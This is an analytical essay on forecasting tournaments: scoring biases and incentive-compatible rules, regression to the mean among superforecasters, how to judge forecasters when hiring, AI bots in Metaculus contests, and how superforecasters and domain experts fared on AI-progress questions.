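A ranking that counts questions as they resolve can favour the wrong people for years. Metaculus gives an example of 100 questions, each with a 20% chance of resolving Yes within ten years. After nine years about 18 have resolved, all Yes, because questions can resolve No only at the deadline. A forecaster who always said 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, better than the 0.64 of one who correctly said 20%. In the last year two more questions resolve Yes and 80 resolve No, which lowers the 20% forecaster's average to 0.16, while the 50% forecaster's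 stays at 0.25.

The forum post *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found a similar pattern in 41 questions about when something would happen in AI. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted. For five of those six, forecasters had given less than a 25% chance of the event happening that early. The post notes that this is weak evidence that AI is moving faster than forecasters expected, because the questions were mostly long-range, and the first to resolve in such a set tend to be those where the event came earlier than predicted.

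Waiting until a question's scheduled date to count it, as Metaculus did, removes the bias. In the example, that means waiting ten years for a ranking, so contests that need a winner sooner have to use questions with short deadlines.

Some scoring rules add to the problem. Sempere and Lawsen found in 2021 that Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public platform, weighted forecasts by the share of a question's life that they covered, but measured that life up to the actual resolution. Suppose a question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. If it resolves Yes, the first two weeks count as the whole question; otherwise they count as 2/52 of it. Someone who forecasts x for those two weeks and 0% afterwards expects a penalty of

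0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52)x²

This is lowest at x = 74%, although the forecaster's actual belief is 10%. Dividing by the planned length of the question fixes the rule, and Metaculus already did this. However, forecasters then earn few points on questions that resolve early, which confused new users. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the flaw to IARPA during the original tournament, but other participants voted not to correct it.

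### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins. Their solution is to add a lottery. On each question, every forecaster gets a score s, equal to 1 minus the Brier score. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning that question's lottery is

1/n + (1/n)(s − the average s of the others)

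These chances are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.96, 0.84 and 0.64, so their chances of winning the lottery are 41%, 35% and 25%. Forecasters can't change each other's scores, so they can improve their chances only by raising their own expected score, which is highest for an honest forecast if the scoring rule is proper. Whoever wins the most lotteries wins the contest. Honest forecasting is still the best strategy if forecasters regard the questions as independent, and the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100% as the number of questions grows.

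The best forecaster's chance of winning the tournament rises very slowly as questions are added, because each question's lottery adds luck of its own. With n contestants, a forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning a question, even when they are certain and right and all their rivals are certain and wrong. With 300 contestants, that is less than 1%. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n. This is better than the n² log n in the original proof, but still a lot for a large field.

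Frongillo and colleagues propose holding a single lottery at the end. The organiser totals each forecaster's scores and draws the winner with probability proportional to exp(ηT), where T is the forecaster's total and η is a number the organiser sets. One question can change T by at most 1, so when η is small, the chance of winning rises almost linearly with the score on that question, and forecasters do best by reporting close to their true beliefs. The paper proves that if η is below 1/4, a forecaster never gains by reporting a probability more than 4η away from their belief. The number of questions needed to pick a good forecaster grows only with log n, where n is the number of forecasters. This is the same rate as for picking the highest scorer when everyone is honest.

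The method is less practical than its growth rate suggests. Suppose an organiser with 100 forecasters wants to be 95% sure of picking someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. The published formulas guarantee this with about 440,000 questions for the lottery on each question, 170,000 for the single lottery, and 1,500 for picking the highest scorer if everyone forecasts honestly. These are worst-case guarantees, and fewer questions might be enough, but the single lottery is close to random in a short contest. The proof sets η at 0.0025 for this case. At that value, a forecaster who beats a rival's average Brier score by 0.1 over 100 questions, which is a very large gap, is only 3% likelier to win. A larger η would favour the better forecaster more strongly but also leave more room for dishonest forecasts.

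In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either lottery, which they attribute partly to organisers not wanting to pick winners at random. Their own method is designed to remove luck instead of adding it. To score a person on one question, it finds the other forecasters who did best on the remaining questions, averages their forecasts on this one, and measures how far the person was from that average. The question's own outcome isn't used in the score, so a forecaster who said 6% when the average was 4% loses very little even if the event happens.

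Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on a 2023 contest in which 1,683 people answered the same 50 questions, and on data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In both, the new scores predicted people's Brier scores on other questions better than their ordinary Brier scores did. This makes the method the most promising of these for finding good forecasters with few questions. However, they haven't proved that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, and the method would penalize someone who correctly sees something the best of the crowd has missed.

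## What a good record is worth in hiring and on questions about AI

A high rank is useful to an employer or a journalist only if the forecaster is likely to do well again. Atanasov and Himmelstein report the correlation between people's final ranks in consecutive seasons of the Good Judgment Project. For people who gave probabilities, it was 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. The project also ran prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and ranked traders by their earnings. The correlations for traders were lower, at 0.25 and 0.18.

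### How far top forecasters fall back

A correlation of about 0.4 implies a lot of regression to the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The next season, they can expect to average 0.4 × 2.42 = 0.97 standard deviations above it, which is about the 83rd percentile, and only about one in eight would finish in the top 2% again. A client who hires one of them expecting a one-in-fifty forecaster is probably getting someone closer to one in six. For the market traders, the same calculation gives the 67th to 73rd percentile.

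Superforecasters seem to be an exception to regression toward the mean. Barbara Mellers, who ran the Good Judgment Project with Philip Tetlock, and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters did not regress for two years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which gives a correlation of 0.65 between one year's performance and the next across all forecasters and says that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. Kokotajlo concludes that superforecasters' success wasn't mostly luck.

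The two figures are hard to reconcile if results depend only on the individual. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.65, about a quarter of the top 2% should repeat, not 70%. The difference is probably because the project changed how these people worked. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* describes how the project put the top 2% together in elite teams, whose members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question each other.

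Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, estimated how much the elite teams improved forecasters' accuracy. To get an invitation, a forecaster had to answer at least 45 questions and score in the top 2% of their experimental group. People just above and just below the cut-off were about equally skilled, so a jump in the next year's accuracy at that point should come from the invitation and what followed it. The jump was 0.265 standard deviations of single-question scores, with a standard error of 0.035. This estimate includes people who declined the invitation, so the effect of joining was probably larger. Some of the effect may come from training, which all the elite teams but only some of the other forecasters received.

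A jump of 0.265 is large for a season average, because averages over a season vary much less than scores on one question. If luck on one question has 7.6 times the variance of skill, as the Good Judgment Project's split-half data imply, averages over 100 questions have a standard deviation of about 0.35, and the jump is three-quarters of that. At a correlation of 0.65, the top 2% would fall from 2.42 to 1.57 standard deviations above the mean, and being on elite teams would raise them to about 2.3. About 63% of them would then finish in the top 2% again, close to the reported 70%.

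This calculation is rough because it combines different samples, and the 0.65 may already include some of the teams' effect. But it shows that superforecasters could have regressed about as much as expected while their scores hardly moved. An employer who hires one of them to work alone should expect the regression without a team's help to offset it.

### What to ask an applicant for

Employers can allow for regression to the mean by multiplying an applicant's lead over the other forecasters by the score's reliability. Suppose an applicant's average Peer score is 15 points above the average of the people they competed with. If Peer scores mix luck and skill as the Good Judgment Project's scores did, the earlier reliability formulas give the expected future leads in the table, for a varied crowd and for one whose skill varies a third as widely.

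| Effective number of questions | Expected lead, varied crowd | Expected lead, strong crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 50 | 13 | 6 |
| 200 | 14 | 11 |

If luck affects everyone's score equally, the correction doesn't need to be larger for someone who came first. It should be larger for a winner in a field like the one Aldous simulated, where less accurate contestants also have more variable scores.

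To use the table, an employer needs the applicant's full record, including the contests that went badly. The record should cover questions that other people also answered, and the employer should count a group of related questions as fewer than the same number of unrelated ones. On an open platform, a fair test is to compare each of the applicant's forecasts with the crowd's forecast at that time. That doesn't penalise someone who forecast once and never updated, and it shows whether they knew anything the crowd didn't.

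Employers should also choose the measure before they see the scores. Metaculus recommends this for comparing platforms, because people who have seen the results can usually find a scoring method that favours the side they prefer. Similarly, an applicant who can choose between a rank, a medal count and an average can present whichever looks best.

The record should come with a confidence interval, and for short records it matters how the applicant calculated it. Metaculus compared two methods on a bot with an effective total of five questions. A t-test gave an interval from −115 to 130 points per question, while bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws from the observed scores, gave −4 to 10. The bootstrap interval is misleadingly narrow because five scores are too few to show how bad a rare miss might be. For a bot with many more questions, the intervals were much closer, at −14 to 28 for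 the t-test and −8 to 20 for bootstrapping.

### Applicants with short records

Many good applicants have few resolved questions or none. Himmelstein and colleagues call this the cold start problem and studied it over two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Psychological tests, particularly of intelligence, helped predict accuracy when forecasters had little past performance to judge. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the better predictor.

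In the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.27 between accuracy and a combination of four reasoning tests. Two free tests, one of numeracy and one using problems with a tempting wrong answer, did just as well, at 0.28. The correlation was only 0.10 for a test of political knowledge, and essentially zero for having an advanced degree or a high opinion of one's own expertise. These correlations would probably be lower among applicants who are all good at reasoning tests, because their scores would vary less.

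How close someone's forecasts are to the crowd's is a much better guide. Its correlation with accuracy on a separate set of questions was 0.60, and 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question. They also cite an earlier experiment with 30 questions. When two forecasters in it were compared, the one closer to the crowd was more accurate on new questions about 65% of the time. An employer can calculate this closeness within days, without waiting for any question to resolve.

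An employer who judges applicants by how close their forecasts are to the crowd's has to hide the crowd's forecast from them. In another study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, such measures were slightly better at identifying weak forecasters than strong ones. An employer who already has the crowd's forecast also gains little from someone who reproduces it. Closeness to the crowd is therefore more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for choosing from it.

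An employer's best evidence is probably a paid trial on 20 or more unrelated questions that resolve within a month or two. The earlier reliability formula implies that even one or two resolved questions would predict accuracy about as well as the reasoning tests. That may be optimistic, because the split-half data behind the formula probably overstate reliability, but 20 questions should still predict accuracy better than the tests do.

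### What a human rank shows when bots compete

De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first. The contest wasn't over, and he compares such results to exhibition matches. He also works with Preseen, a company whose AI forecaster came third in the spring Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview from earlier in the year, notes that Metaculus's Pros still led every individual bot in its head-to-head comparison. But the best bots are now clearly competitive with strong human forecasters.

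De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis, which makes a person's recent rank harder to interpret. A high rank in 2026 could come from good judgement, skilful use of AI, or copying a good bot. A record from 2022 is better evidence of unaided judgement, but it doesn't show how well the person works with tools that employers would now expect them to use.

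An employer needs to know whether an applicant improves on the AI's forecasts, but scores can almost never show this. Even if the applicant always moved the AI's probability exactly to the true one, typically by five percentage points, confirming the improvement would take about 3,100 questions at even odds, by the earlier arithmetic.

The employer will have to read the applicant's reasoning instead. It can ask where the applicant disagrees with an AI forecast and why, then check whether the applicant found a real mistake, such as a misread resolution rule or an outdated figure. De Neufville argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that, since a single probability is hard to act on. A leaderboard doesn't measure whether someone can explain this.

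### Does the skill carry over to AI?

Someone who asks a top forecaster about AI has to consider whether the forecaster's record reflects skill and whether that skill applies to AI. Most records come from questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year. Questions about AI often involve a different subject and take longer to resolve.

Tetlock studied both kinds of transfer among political experts in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He measured calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and discrimination (whether events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't). Atanasov and Himmelstein report that experts' scores on questions inside and outside their specialty had a correlation of 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Between short-range and long-range questions, the correlation was 0.53 for calibration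 and 0.44 for discrimination.

Luck in both sets of scores makes these correlations lower than those between the underlying skills. The Good Judgment Project's measures had reliabilities of 0.67 for calibration and 0.74 for discrimination. If Tetlock's measures were equally reliable, the corrected correlations would be about 0.58 for calibration and 0.42 for discrimination across subjects, and 0.79 and 0.59 across time ranges. So a forecaster whose skill is two standard deviations above average in one subject should be roughly one above average in another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also warns that superforecasting ability doesn't necessarily transfer between domains.

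These correlations compare forecasters only with one another. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out. At that range, even the most accurate forecaster in a group may do little better than chance.

### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2023, Metaculus reviewed 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI and found that its Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. When Metaculus simulated the outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were correct, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. But the simulation treated the outcomes as independent, and AI outcomes often aren't. The score is for a crowd, so it is weak evidence about any individual, and Metaculus warned that a good record across these questions didn't guarantee accuracy on any specific one.

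In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four were about AI progress, which both groups underestimated. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

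| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

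The experts beat the superforecasters by an average of 104 points per question on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. A t-test that treated the four questions as independent would give a p-value of about 0.005, which looks like strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

It is much weaker than that, because all four outcomes depended largely on how fast AI models would improve. Anyone who expected faster progress would have done better on every question. By the earlier formula for correlated questions, if the score differences on any two AI questions have a correlation of 0.3, 100 questions carry as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Adding more questions hardly helps, since the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1/0.3. To get more independent tests, researchers have to wait for new surprises or ask about things that depend less on the pace of progress.

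Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters came closer on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. One explanation is that superforecasters generally expect less change than experts do, which helped them on hydrogen and hurt them on AI.

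### Whom to believe about AI

The best argument for listening to top forecasters is that the alternatives have worse credentials. In Tetlock's study, experts who were more in demand with governments, businesses and the media were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Experts' ratings of how relevant their own expertise was did not correlate significantly with their calibration. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters matched experts on questions in the experts' own fields. Kokotajlo notes that Good Judgment Project forecasters who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, which suggests that part of the skill is general.

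But superforecasters did worse than experts on all four AI questions, perhaps because of the habits that make them good at forecasting elsewhere. Tetlock advises forecasters to start from how often similar things have happened before, which works well when the world changes slowly. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that assumed no change did better than individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Contests made up of such questions would tend to favour people who expect little change, and those people will do badly when a field speeds up.

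The second argument seems stronger for questions about how fast AI will improve. A superforecaster's low probability on such a question should count for less than the same person's forecast on an election. But many questions about AI are about institutions, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill by June or a company will go public this year. A good rank should count for more on these, because they look much like the questions that earned top forecasters their records.

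Asking several people also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. But the median can't correct an error everyone shares, and both groups underestimated AI progress.

A good short-range record is much less useful on the risk of human extinction or other long-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists in the tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks and found correlations that were all close to zero. So far, then, accuracy gives no reason to favour either group's forecasts,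 though scores on 38 partly related questions are noisy and the analysis could have missed a weak relationship.

Superforecasters also disagree with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts of AI performance in 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median forecast was low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected the best AI system to score at least 60%. The institute plans to identify who was most accurate on questions like this and see what they believe about other topics. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a later round, which asked about near-term progress on a benchmark and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. This means forecasters' short-range accuracy can eventually be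 compared with their longer-range views.

The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the experts will gain 220 points on the head-to-head scale. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain only 8, so a No would be only weak evidence about which group understands AI better.
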